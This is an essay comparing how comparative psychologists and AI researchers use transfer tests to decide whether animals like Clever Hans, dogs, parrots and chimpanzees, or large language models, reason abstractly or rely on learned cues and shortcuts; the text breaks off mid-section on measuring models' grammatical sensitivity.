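# Transfer tests and associative explanations of apparent reasoning in animals and language models

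## Two explanations for the same clever behaviour

In a transfer test, researchers take a problem that an animal or computer program can already solve, change part of it, and check whether the animal or program still succeeds. Comparative psychologists, who study how different species learn and think, use these tests to choose between two explanations of clever behaviour. The animal may have worked out how the problem works, or it may have learned a cue that happened to accompany the reward. Researchers now face the same choice with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

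### Clever Hans

The best-known cautionary case in this field is Hans, a horse in Berlin whose owner, a retired mathematics teacher named von Osten, had been giving him school lessons for four years by 1904. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot and moving his head. Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped nine and then ten. He gave the factors of 28, told the time, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Von Osten charged no admission and never used a whip, and strangers got correct answers from Hans while von Osten was away. In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, watched for tricks and found none, but they left open whether the horse could think.

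Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist in Berlin, ran the decisive experiments that autumn. He reasoned in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) that a horse able to read and calculate should do so whether or not the questioner knew the answer. He showed Hans cards with numerals on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98 per cent of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in 8 per cent of 49 trials when nobody present did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the sums knowing the answers.

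Pfungst then varied what the horse could see. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 89 per cent of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6 per cent when he could not. With smaller blinders, he strained to peer round the edge, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. He answered 72 per cent of those doubtful trials correctly. Several earlier observers had counted such trials as trials without sight and wrongly concluded that the horse needed no visual signal.

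Hans took his cues from the questioner's head movements. After setting a problem, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this, and onlookers missed it even when searching for signs. Pfungst found that a questioner could turn his back on the horse and still get an answer, although modern retellings often put the cue in the questioner's face. Once Pfungst knew the movement, he could produce it on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20.

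Even the details that admirers had taken for signs of intellect were responses to the questioner's movements. Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number, as if to finish a dull task sooner, because people leaned further forward when they expected a long count. His off-by-one errors, which looked like miscounts, occurred when the questioner's head moved slightly too early or too late.

Pfungst had not watched the early lessons, so his account of how Hans learned this is a reconstruction, though it fits everything he measured later. Von Osten set out wooden pins or the balls of a counting frame, said the number words, and gave Hans bread or carrots when the tapping stopped in the right place. The pins, balls and words kept changing, and the only constant was that von Osten straightened up when the count was complete.

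A problem can be new to an animal and still contain the cue the animal relies on. Von Osten argued, plausibly, that Hans must understand numbers because he solved sums nobody had practised with him, and there were far too many possible sums for him to have memorised each one. But a new sum changed only the numbers, and Hans could still take his cue from the questioner's head.

### Conditioning and generalisation

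Hans learned by association. Associative learning strengthens or weakens links between cues, actions and outcomes according to experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes its two common forms. In classical conditioning, an animal comes to respond to one event because that event has occurred together with another. Dogs salivate at the taste of food without training. If a bell regularly sounds as the food arrives, they come to salivate at the bell alone, as in Ivan Pavlov's experiments. In operant conditioning, an animal's behaviour changes because of what follows it. A cat faced with a puzzle box that holds food tries different movements until one happens to open the box. Over many attempts, the successful movement becomes more frequent and the useless ones drop away. Hans's tapping is an example of operant conditioning, because stopping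 at the head jerk got him a carrot.

In either form, what an animal learns can carry over to new situations. *Searching for nothing* (Pinto and Salgado, 2023) gives a standard example of stimulus generalisation, the tendency to respond to things that resemble the one in training. Pigeons that had learned to respond to a 1000-hertz tone for food also responded to other tones, but less so the further a tone was from 1000 hertz. So an animal that has learned only a cue will still do well on new problems if they are similar enough to the old ones. Because associative learning predicts some transfer, a researcher who wants to rule it out has to ask what kind it predicts.

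### Surface, structure and the transfer test

A problem's surface is how it looks or is worded, and its structure is the set of relations that determines its correct answer. Adding three pins to four pins looks different from adding three balls to four balls, but the answer is seven for the same reason. A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer in training or testing but doesn't make it right. The jerk of von Osten's head was a shortcut because it coincided with the answer seven but had no part in making three and four add up to seven.

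A lean explanation of clever behaviour credits the solver only with learned cues, habits or statistical regularities, while a rich explanation credits it with abstract reasoning, such as inference about causes. Many psychologists have treated the lean explanation as the default, partly because of Morgan's Canon, a rule that favours explaining behaviour by "lower" mental faculties where these suffice. A transfer test is designed so that the two explanations predict different behaviour. The experimenter can change the surface of the problem and keep its structure, in which case a solver that relied on the old appearance should do worse, or keep the surface and change the structure, so that the old response becomes wrong.

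Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2014) studied how much planning dogs need to get food by pulling the board it rests on, in *Dogs learn to solve the support problem based on perceptual cues*. They gave 37 Border Collies a choice between two yellow boards on a black platform. One board had a piece of sausage on it, and the other had a piece beside it, which the dog couldn't get by pulling the board. The dogs chose at chance in the first ten trials, but 13 of them learned to pull the board with the sausage on it over three to six sessions.

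Those 13 dogs might have understood that a board carries along whatever rests on it. Or they might have learned to look for sausage on a yellow background, or sausage that touches a board. Any of these would have led to the same choices in the original task, so Müller and colleagues built three altered versions. In the contact version, the useless sausage touched its board from the side. In the cut-out version, it lay in a hole in the board. In the gap version, each board had a break in it, either in front of the sausage or behind it. The researchers predicted how a dog would do on each version, compared with the original task, depending on what it had learned.

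| What the dog learned to look for | Contact version | Cut-out version | Gap version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sausage on a yellow background | Worse | Same | Chance |
| Sausage in line with the board | Worse | Chance | Chance |
| Sausage touching the board | Chance | Same | Chance |
| Sausage with board visible around it | Worse | Worse | Chance |
| Unbroken connection from board to sausage | Chance | Same or worse | Same |
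| Sausage at the higher level | Same | Chance | Chance |
| Sausage that the board will carry along | Same | Same | Same |

No two rows are alike, so a dog's results on all three versions together narrow down which cues it could have been using. Failure on the gap version alone leaves five possibilities. But each dog had only 12 trials per version, so it is hard to tell "worse" from "same" in any single animal. Müller and colleagues concluded that the dogs had solved the original problem by perceptual cues.

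Transfer test results are often ambiguous. In *Transfer of physical understanding in a non-tool-using parrot*, van Horik and Emery (2016) tested eight parrots that had to pull a tray of food through a gap. In one task the trays were the same size and the gaps differed; in the other the gaps were the same and the trays differed. Both tasks have the same structure because the tray has to fit through the gap. Six birds learned whichever task came first, and four of those six then solved the other. Van Horik and Emery interpret this as the birds generalising a learned rule to a new problem. That may be right, but the birds had up to 100 trials at the second task, and only one of the four solved it spontaneously. The other three could have applied a learned rule or learned much of the second task from scratch.

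### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a short run of digits. The model handles each token as a single unit, so a common number such as 100 can enter as one symbol rather than three digits (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025, *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*).

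The function's behaviour depends on its weights, typically billions of adjustable numbers that are random at the start of training. The training software works through a body of text and, at each point, calculates a penalty from the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is near zero when the probability is close to one and large when the probability is close to zero. The software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody specifies which features of the text the model should use. Learning that a stock phrase usually ends in a certain word lowers the penalty, and so would learning a general procedure for adding numbers.

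Developers then train the model further with feedback. People compare its answers and mark the better one, or a program checks whether its mathematics is correct or its code runs. Training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. Many recent models have learned in this way to write out long intermediate working before they answer. This training resembles operant conditioning and carries a similar risk. As with the carrots von Osten gave his horse for correct answers, the reward depends on the output, so it can reinforce whatever process produced that output.

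A finished model's weights normally stay fixed during use. The user supplies a prompt, the model produces one token, the software adds that token to the text, and the cycle repeats. The model's behaviour can still change during a conversation through in-context learning, in which it uses examples or feedback in its prompt without any change to its weights. Suppose a prompt pairs "lamp" with "pmal" and "bread" with "daerb", and then gives "stone". A model that continues with "enots" has picked up the rule from two examples, but it does not retain the rule without the prompt. Researchers can therefore give the same model a thousand versions of a problem and start afresh each time, whereas a parrot carries its experience of one version of a test into the next.

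Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, compares AI systems to Clever Hans in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a lecture she gave at a machine-learning conference in 2025. She thinks high scores on benchmarks, the standard question sets of AI research, often make a system look more capable than it is. One reason is contamination, which means that the training data contains test questions or close variants of them. Another is that the questions contain unintended cues to their answers, which a system can use as shortcuts. She wants AI researchers to adopt the practices of people who study animals and infants, especially designing control experiments that could disprove their own favourite hypothesis.

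Failure can also mislead. Voudouris and colleagues note that language models' trouble with sums of large numbers often came from the way tokenization splits long strings of digits, though it had looked like a lack of any grasp of arithmetic. Performance rose sharply when researchers reduced that problem.

### What would count as evidence

Whether the subject is a horse, a parrot or a language model, a result favours one explanation over the other only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose Hans is given a sum he has never met. If the questioner knows the total, a horse that adds and a horse that watches heads will both get it right, so a correct answer is almost no evidence for either explanation. If the questioner does not know the total, only a horse that adds should get it right. Pfungst could set up the second case because he suspected that the questioner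 was involved. With most animals, and with a model trained on more text than anyone could read, there are more possible shortcuts, and nobody is sure that all of them have been identified.

Researchers hold roughly three positions. The associative view is that learned cues and statistical regularities explain the successes seen so far, and that a richer explanation is justified only by results they cannot explain. The abstract view is that some animals and some models represent relations such as cause and support, and apply them to problems with new surface features. The mixed view is that understanding is a matter of degree, so the same animal or model may learn a relation by association, use it flexibly in some situations and rely on shortcuts in others.

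## The case for associative and statistical explanations

### Morgan's Canon

Conwy Lloyd Morgan, the British psychologist who gave Morgan's Canon its name, had a terrier called Tony who could open a gate. Morgan had seen the trick begin by chance, but an onlooker might have concluded that Tony understood latches. In the passage that Futility Closet's *Using One’s Head* (2015) reproduces, Tony had been looking out for three or four minutes when he happened to put his head under the latch and lifted it. He pulled back and had begun looking out somewhere else when he noticed the gate swinging open and bolted.

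Under Morgan's rule, published in 1894, explanations that use lower mental faculties are preferred to those that use higher ones, on a scale from instinct up to reason. He placed what he called intelligence, which included learning by association, between the two, and Tony's trick belonged there. Steward (2018), in *Morgan's Canon*, points out that the rule applies only when there is no independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty, a limit that Morgan set and many later users have ignored. If other experiments had already shown that terriers understand latches, the Canon would not forbid explaining Tony's trick that way.

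Most researchers today read the Canon as a preference for simple explanations, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Morgan rejected simplicity as a test because he thought the human-like explanation was often the simpler one, as when we say that a dog opened the gate because it wanted to get out and knew how. Researchers also disagree about what counts as simple. Voudouris, in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, lists nine definitions in use and shows that they conflict. When two puffins appeared to scratch themselves with sticks, some researchers thought an accident was the simpler explanation, since tool use is rare among animals. Others thought tool use was simpler, since puffins already handle materials when they build nests.

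Another reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Adrian Currie, bases the Canon on evolution. Mental processes that are ancient and evolve easily should occur in more species, so they are a better first guess about any particular species. This reading suits the lean view best because it rests on a factual claim that researchers can check.

### How common associative learning is

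Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, assembles the evidence for that claim in *Simple minds*. The last major survey she cites, by Euan Macphail in 1982, set a strict standard, requiring evidence of classical and operant conditioning and of two further effects characteristic of associative learning in mammals. In overshadowing, an animal learns less about a cue when a second cue accompanies it. In blocking, an animal learns less about a new cue because it appears alongside one that already predicts the outcome. Macphail found evidence of associative learning in fish, amphibians, reptiles and birds as well as mammals. Later experimenters reported blocking in invertebrates, including snails.

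Humans also learn by association. *Simple minds* (Heyes, 2012) cites work in which people who learned associations more efficiently scored higher on intelligence tests, even after the researchers controlled for working memory and processing speed. People also show blocking when they have to respond too quickly to reflect. Most defenders of associative explanations accept that people reason as well, so the human evidence shows that a species can reason and still do a good deal of its learning by association, not that reasoning is an illusion.

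Proponents of the lean view use these findings to estimate how likely each explanation is before an experiment begins. Suppose a researcher thinks association is four times as likely as causal reasoning to explain a bird's success at some task. The bird then passes a transfer test that a reasoning bird would be twice as likely to pass as an associating one. Association is still twice as likely as causal reasoning. The result would favour causal reasoning only if a reasoning bird were more than four times as likely to pass.

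Sara Shettleworth, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, defended "killjoy" explanations in a 2010 paper, *Clever Animals and Killjoy Explanations in Comparative Psychology*. In the abstract, quoted by Improbable Research's *Psychology* (2010), she observed that many complex things in biology arise from simple ones, such as insect societies that organise themselves, yet people are often disappointed when an animal's clever behaviour turns out to have a simple cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, she argued that crows that seem to solve a problem by insight may be using their natural repertoire of behaviour or following cues in front of them. She added that psychologists keep finding simple, unconscious processes behind human behaviour as well. Explaining a crow's behaviour by such processes therefore doesn't imply a sharp divide between crows and people.

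### An associative explanation of generosity

A lean explanation is useful only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. Heyes gives an example by reinterpreting an experiment that Horner and colleagues published in 2011. Six female chimpanzees chose plastic tokens from a bucket. Tokens of one colour earned a piece of banana for the chooser alone, and tokens of the other colour earned one each for her and a partner in the next enclosure. The chimpanzees more often chose the token that fed both animals, but they chose at random when the next enclosure was empty. Horner and colleagues took this as evidence that the choosers were sensitive to their partners' needs.

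The banana came wrapped in paper that rustled loudly. Each chimpanzee heard rustling just before she ate, so she could have come to like the sound itself through Pavlovian conditioning. The token that fed both chimpanzees was followed by two bursts of rustling, compared with one for the token that fed only the chooser. On Heyes's account, the chimpanzees chose the token that was followed by more of a sound they liked. That would also explain why they chose at random when the next enclosure was empty, since no second chimpanzee was there to unwrap food.

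The two explanations lead to different predictions about friends and relatives. A chimpanzee that cares about others might favour her kin, her close companions or an animal that had recently helped her, whereas one that simply likes the rustling should have no such preference. Horner and colleagues looked for these differences and found none. Heyes counts this in favour of association but admits that the measure may have been too insensitive, and with only six choosers that is a serious possibility. She proposes a cleaner test in which the rustling comes from the partner's enclosure while the chooser can see that the partner is getting no food. A chooser who wants the sound should keep picking the same token, while one who wants her partner fed should stop.

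### What association predicts about transfer

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known mathematical rule for associative learning in 1972. It gives the change in the strength of a cue's association, V, after a single trial:

change in V = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here α is how noticeable the cue is, β is how quickly the outcome produces learning, and λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support. ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, or how strongly the animal already expects the outcome. The bracketed term is therefore the size of the animal's surprise. When the animal fully expects the outcome, this term is zero and the animal learns nothing more.

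Suppose an animal loses its food whenever it drags it over a hole with a coloured rim. The hole and the rim are both cues for the loss. Let αβ be 0.2 for each cue and λ be 1, and let both cues start with an associative strength of zero.

| Trial | Combined strength before the trial | Change in each cue | Strength of each cue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12 | 0.32 |
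| 3 | 0.64 | 0.2 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.072 | 0.392 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.002 | 0.497 |

The combined strength of the hole and the rim approaches 1, so each cue approaches 0.5. If the animal had trained with the hole alone, the hole's strength would have approached 1. Adding the rim therefore halves the hole's strength, which is the overshadowing that Macphail looked for.

Now the experimenter removes the rim. The hole still causes the loss, so an animal that understood holes should avoid this one as firmly as before. For an animal that had only learned by association, the remaining cue has a strength of 0.5. If avoidance is proportional to strength, the animal avoids the hole half as strongly as before. Association therefore predicts partial transfer, and a researcher who finds it has no reason yet to credit the animal with partial understanding.

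The animal's history matters just as much, so the same rule can yield full transfer, half transfer or none. If the animal has already learned about plain holes until their strength is 1, the rim gains no strength when it appears, because the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0. This effect is called blocking. If the rim is then removed, the animal avoids the hole exactly as before, so an associative learner shows perfect transfer. If it had learned about the rim first, the hole would have gained no strength, and removing the rim would abolish the avoidance.

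That range is also a weakness, because a researcher who doesn't know what an animal experienced before the experiment can assume a history that fits almost any result. An associative explanation yields a prediction only if researchers control the animal's experience, or at least state what they assume about it, before seeing how the animal performs.

### Relations an animal can see

Some animals respond to relations between objects, and cues like the colour of a rim cannot explain this. In *Darwin's Mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued that many species can learn first-order relations, which an animal can perceive directly (such as one object touching another or being larger than another), but that only humans reason about higher-order relations, which depend on the abstract roles that things play. For example, a shelf holding up a book and a rope holding up a bucket look different,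 but each supports something against gravity. On this view, an animal could learn what each arrangement looks like without treating both as cases of support.

Experiments on "same" and "different" illustrate the argument. Pigeons and baboons can learn to tell an array of sixteen identical pictures from an array of sixteen different ones, and can do so with pictures they have never seen. This transfer could reflect an abstract concept of sameness, but the animals do much worse when the arrays contain only a few pictures. An animal with the concept should have little trouble with two pictures. The drop would be expected if the animals judge how varied an array looks, since two different pictures offer little variety.

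*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) describes an experiment in which ducklings imprinted on a pair of identical objects and later preferred to approach identical pairs of new objects. The ducklings had no earlier training that could have taught them the relation through reward. This is good evidence against the idea that animals learn every relation by conditioning, but weaker evidence against Penn and colleagues, because a duckling can see whether two objects match.

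Their claim implies that a transfer test needs more than new colours, shapes and materials. Changing those features can rule out a learned colour as the cue, but an animal that has learned a visible relation such as contact will transfer it to the new objects, because the contact is still there. The experimenter also has to include a case where the visible and causal relations do not occur together, as Müller and colleagues did when they let the useless sausage touch the side of its board.

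### Statistical explanations of language models

Language models predict text by learning statistical regularities in it. It is an open question whether those regularities amount to more than stock phrases and familiar patterns.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati uses the term "approximate retrieval" for a lean explanation of models' success. As Melanie Mitchell describes it in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a model can answer a question that was not in its training text, without the ability the question is meant to test, by interpolating from similar questions and answers. If the training text contains hundreds of puzzles about two trains approaching each other, a model might adapt their solutions to a puzzle with new speeds and distances. Searching the training text for the exact question would then find no contamination,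 even though the model had relied on similar puzzles in that text. The idea resembles stimulus generalisation in pigeons. The tones used with pigeons can be compared by frequency, but there is no agreed measure of how similar two word problems are, so a determined sceptic can call any correct answer approximate retrieval.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in the other corners, it classified them by position and got them wrong. Position had predicted the correct answer perfectly in training, and nothing in the training favored shape over position. Ordinary test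 sets hide this failure because they usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same coincidences.

Nobody can list every such coincidence in a language model's training text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead argued that a system trained on human text to predict the next word should make fewer errors when the correct output is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, on eleven tasks.

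One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of thirteen, "stay" becomes "fgnl". The decoding procedure is the same whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an improbable string of words. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was improbable. It also did better with a shift of thirteen, which is common online, than with rarer shifts that need the same procedure.

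The gap is strong evidence that GPT-4 was not simply carrying out the procedure. But 13 per cent accuracy on improbable sentences is far better than guessing, which would almost never produce the right sentence. GPT-4 must have extracted a good deal of information from the letters and used what is probable in English to fill in or override the rest, much as a person does when reading bad handwriting.

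These figures are now out of date. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to write out long working before answering. It did far better than its predecessors, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. It still did better when the answer was probable text, and it wrote less working in those cases. If a newer model makes almost no mistakes on a task, its accuracy can't reveal an effect of probability, but the amount of working it writes still might.

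### Should association be the default?

In *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, Buckner describes the standard method in comparative psychology as accepting a cognitive explanation only after ruling out associative ones. Researchers who follow this method therefore treat an inconclusive experiment as favoring an associative explanation. Several philosophers have asked what justifies this default.

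Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss, whose 2014 paper the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, ask why the sceptical hypothesis should be the null hypothesis, which stands until it is refuted. Researchers could just as well start by assuming that animals do have the ability. William Bausman and Marta Halina add that the term "null hypothesis" takes its authority from statistics. In a statistical test, the null hypothesis attributes a difference to other sources of variation, and the design of the experiment lets researchers calculate how large a difference such variation would produce. Researchers have no such calculation for the hypothesis that the animal learned by association, which is one substantive theory of what the animal did, competing with another.

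Irina Mikhalevich challenges the argument that favors associative explanations because association is widespread. If researchers credit association whenever the evidence is undecided, their records will fill up with cases of association, and those records can't then justify the practice. This objection would be damaging if the case for association rested on undecided experiments, but Macphail's survey provides a reply because he looked for overshadowing and blocking, which are positive signs of associative learning. His survey can't establish that an animal capable of association used it to solve a particular problem, since people are also capable of association but don't use it to do long division.

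Heyes defends associative explanations but doesn't treat them as the default. She points out that evolutionary arguments sometimes favour reasoning instead. Large brains need a lot of energy, which is a reason to expect reasoning to be rare, but this reason doesn't apply to a species that already has a large brain. Chimpanzees are also closely related to humans, who certainly reason. Heyes wants researchers to consider association seriously in every case and then do the experiment. Steward goes further and sides with the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick, who holds that researchers should endorse neither explanation when the evidence doesn't favour one over the other.

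Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) built two computer models of how jays and their relatives decide where to hide food. One replays stored memories of earlier visits to each hiding place. The other keeps no such record and strengthens or weakens its preference for a place according to what happened there. Voudouris reports that both models can account for the results of 28 experiments. Someone who treats association as the default would conclude that the birds don't relive the past, whereas Fitzpatrick's rule favours neither model. A defender of the lean view can instead regard the associative model as more probable, because such learning is so common, while accepting that the 28 experiments have not settled the matter. This seems the most defensible form of the lean view, because it keeps the evidence about how common association is and gives up only the assumption that association is the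 correct explanation by default.

Halina (2022) raises a different difficulty in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka use the term "unlimited associative learning" for a powerful kind of association found in some animals. An animal capable of it can learn the value of new combinations of cues and new sequences of actions, build further learning on these, and change its behaviour when the value of an outcome changes. Halina argues that such learning can explain success on the standard tests of causal reasoning. This seems to support the lean view, but it also makes testing against that view pointless, because a null hypothesis that can explain every success will never be rejected, however the animals perform.

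A defender of association can reply that the theory is still informative, because even this kind of learning needs relevant experience to build on and should fail without it. Halina recommends studying errors, limits and biases rather than treating success as the main evidence, because rival mechanisms are more likely to differ there. The cipher experiments examined GPT-4's errors in this way. Its correct answers alone fit either explanation, but it failed more often on improbable sentences, which a system that only applied the decoding procedure would not be expected to do.

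## The case for abstract reasoning

In the 1990s, the psychologists Josep Call and Michael Tomasello favoured a lean explanation of chimpanzee behaviour, in which chimpanzees predict what others will do from past experience without understanding the goals and perceptions behind it. Part of the evidence came from Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy, whose chimpanzees begged for food as readily from people with buckets over their heads as from people facing them. By 2008 Call and Tomasello had changed their minds and argued for a rich explanation, in which chimpanzees do understand others' goals and perceptions. They base this argument on several experiments taken together, because they accept that a lean explanation is almost always available for any single one.

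### One ability or many rules

The newer experiments made chimpanzees compete for food, as they do in the wild, instead of begging from a helpful person. *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (Call and Tomasello, 2008) describes several in which the competitor was a person in a glass booth. When one side of the booth had an opaque barrier, chimpanzees preferred the food on that side, where the person couldn't see them coming. When they had to reach through a tunnel, they chose an opaque one more often than a clear one, although they couldn't see the person from either. In another version, the person had lowered her head and could only listen. One tunnel now had a noisy door and the other a silent one, and the chimpanzees had learned about the doors earlier in a different setting. From the first trials, they reached more often through the silent door.

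A lean explanation might be that the chimpanzees follow one rule about barriers, another about tunnels and a third about noise. The rich explanation is that they know that others see and hear. Call and Tomasello list sixteen studies of what chimpanzees understand about perception and knowledge, and ten more on goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two researchers had accepted in 2006 that both explanations fitted the data, but they preferred the rich one because it unified the results, while the lean one required a new rule for each result.

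To describe this unity, the psychologist Andrew Whiten suggests that an animal may combine many cues into one "intervening variable", which then guides many responses, an idea Buckner takes up in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*. Suppose a chimpanzee uses four cues to what a rival can see (eyes, posture, barriers and windows) and has three responses (take the food, wait or hide its approach). Linking every cue directly to every response takes 4 × 3 = 12 links. If the cues all feed one estimate of whether the rival can see the food, and that estimate controls the responses, 4 + 3 = 7 links are enough. With ten cues and ten responses, the figures are 100 and 20. Transfer should also differ. If a chimpanzee with the single estimate learns that a new kind of screen blocks sight, it should adjust all its responses at once, whereas one with separate links would have to learn each response to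 the screen individually.

This argument supports the rich explanation less strongly than the number of studies suggests. Sceptics accept that chimpanzees sort situations into fairly abstract classes, such as "direct line of gaze", and one rule about such a class could explain several of the food experiments. The rich explanation also leaves some results unexplained. Buckner reports that both sides accept that chimpanzees do well in competitive tasks but largely fail cooperative ones, so anyone who credits chimpanzees with a general understanding of seeing has to explain why they so often fail to use it when begging. In *What Chimpanzees Know about Seeing, Revisited*, Call and Tomasello (2010) themselves hold that neither conditioning nor a theory of mind explains all the results.

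### Rules invented after the fact

The philosophers Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers object that the lean account "predicts" a new finding only after somebody has discovered it, by adding a rule to fit it (2013, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, argue that researchers rarely have concrete evidence that the animals had the experience they would have needed to learn the rule.

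Suitable behavioural rules are especially hard to find for some of the studies of goals. In one, chimpanzees left sooner when a person was playing with a box of food than when he was trying to open it. His movements were identical in both cases and only what he had done just before differed, so a defender of rules has to add rules about context. In another, six chimpanzees raised by humans watched a person switch on a light with his foot. If he had been holding a heavy bucket in his hands, the chimpanzees mostly used their own hands to work the light. If his hands had been free, they quite often used their feet as he had. Call and Tomasello argue that behavioural rules can't explain this, because a rule for predicting what a person will do doesn't specify how to work the light oneself. Their claim is too strong, since the bucket may have drawn the chimpanzees' attention away from the foot.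 But until somebody tests that possibility, it is another explanation after the fact.

Sceptics reply that chimpanzees aren't telepathic, so they can only judge what a rival sees from things they can observe. Any hypothesis that a chimpanzee understands seeing can therefore be matched by one that it responds only to those observable things. The logic is sound, but it would mean that no experimental result could count against the lean account. Call and Tomasello point out that the same argument would rule out crediting young children with an understanding of goals and perception, since many of the chimpanzee experiments copy experiments with infants.

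Fletcher and Carruthers's complaint about invented rules is fair against a theorist who will supply whatever rule the latest result requires, but it does not apply to every associative explanation. Heyes, for example, explained the chimpanzees' apparent generosity by identifying a particular sound in the procedure, and predicted what would happen if the sound came without the partner's food.

### The human yardstick

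Buckner thinks sceptics also misdefine the abilities they deny to animals. He calls this error "anthropofabulation", which means defining an ability by human performance while exaggerating how well humans perform. Povinelli, for example, holds that an animal has a theory of mind only if it reasons about the causal role of mental states across very different situations. Yet he concedes that people don't rely on this ability in most everyday dealings with others. Some sceptics likewise argue that animals lack memories of past episodes because they don't consciously replay them, although human memory is largely a reconstruction and often includes events that never happened.

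Buckner's remedy comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that an explanation of a mental operation common to people and animals should apply to both. Researchers should therefore apply the same scepticism and the same test conditions to both sides of a comparison. Experimenters have compared the scores of children tested on the lap of someone they knew with those of chimpanzees tested with a stranger behind Plexiglas.

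Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, applies this to neural networks. Critics say that networks need far more examples than people do, but Buckner argues that this comparison undercounts human examples. Human vision takes in about ten images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets about 6,000 views of it, and the brain replays memories during sleep. He estimates that the infant has had tens of thousands of examples rather than one. He doesn't claim that this establishes a deep similarity between networks and minds, and it couldn't. If people rely on shortcuts more than they suppose, that lowers the standard for being like a human, but it isn't evidence that a network or a chimpanzee reasons.

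Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, identify two further biases. "Auxiliary oversight" means treating a model's failure as proof that it lacks the ability, without considering what else the task required. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means assuming that a model has no real competence if it succeeds by a different method from ours. They imagine a model that has learned a general procedure for addition that no human uses. They argue that the model can add if the procedure works on new sums.

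An unfamiliar method can still be a reason for suspicion. The network that distinguished stars from moons by their position also used a method no person would choose, and it failed when the shapes moved. Millière and Rathkopf can accept this because they judge a strategy by whether it is robust and general. By that standard, a difference from human thinking counts against a model only if it makes the model fail on some version of the problem.

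### Competence and performance

Auxiliary oversight depends on the distinction in linguistics between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is showing it in a particular task. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a competent student may perform badly because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf define a model's competence as its computational capacity to meet the standard of success under fair testing conditions. An auxiliary demand is anything a task requires besides the ability it is meant to measure.

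Tests of object permanence, the ability to track objects that are out of sight, placed such a demand on dogs. In the "invisible displacement" task, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs don't reliably search behind the screen because, as Voudouris and colleagues explain, the container distracts them and they track it instead of the treat. Early researchers concluded that dogs lacked object permanence, but studies using several independent measures now suggest that they have it. Successes on the original task also need careful interpretation, because the final position of the container or the experimenter can reveal where the treat is.

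Tokenization placed a similar demand on language models doing arithmetic. Voudouris and colleagues note that the models' sums improved once researchers reduced this problem. In written addition, people line up the digits from the right, so units stand over units. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left turns 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, and 89012 into 890 and 12. The last token holds only units in the first number but tens and units in the second, so the model has to work out which digits belong together before it can add. Language models have now proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so it would have been wrong to conclude from their bad sums that they could not handle mathematics.

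Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found a third case in 2024, when they tested whether models were sensitive to grammar. Millière and Rathkopf describe how they compared two methods. One was to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which was the better sentence. The other was to ask nothing and compare the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences. The log probability of a whole sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

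log P(sentence) = Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

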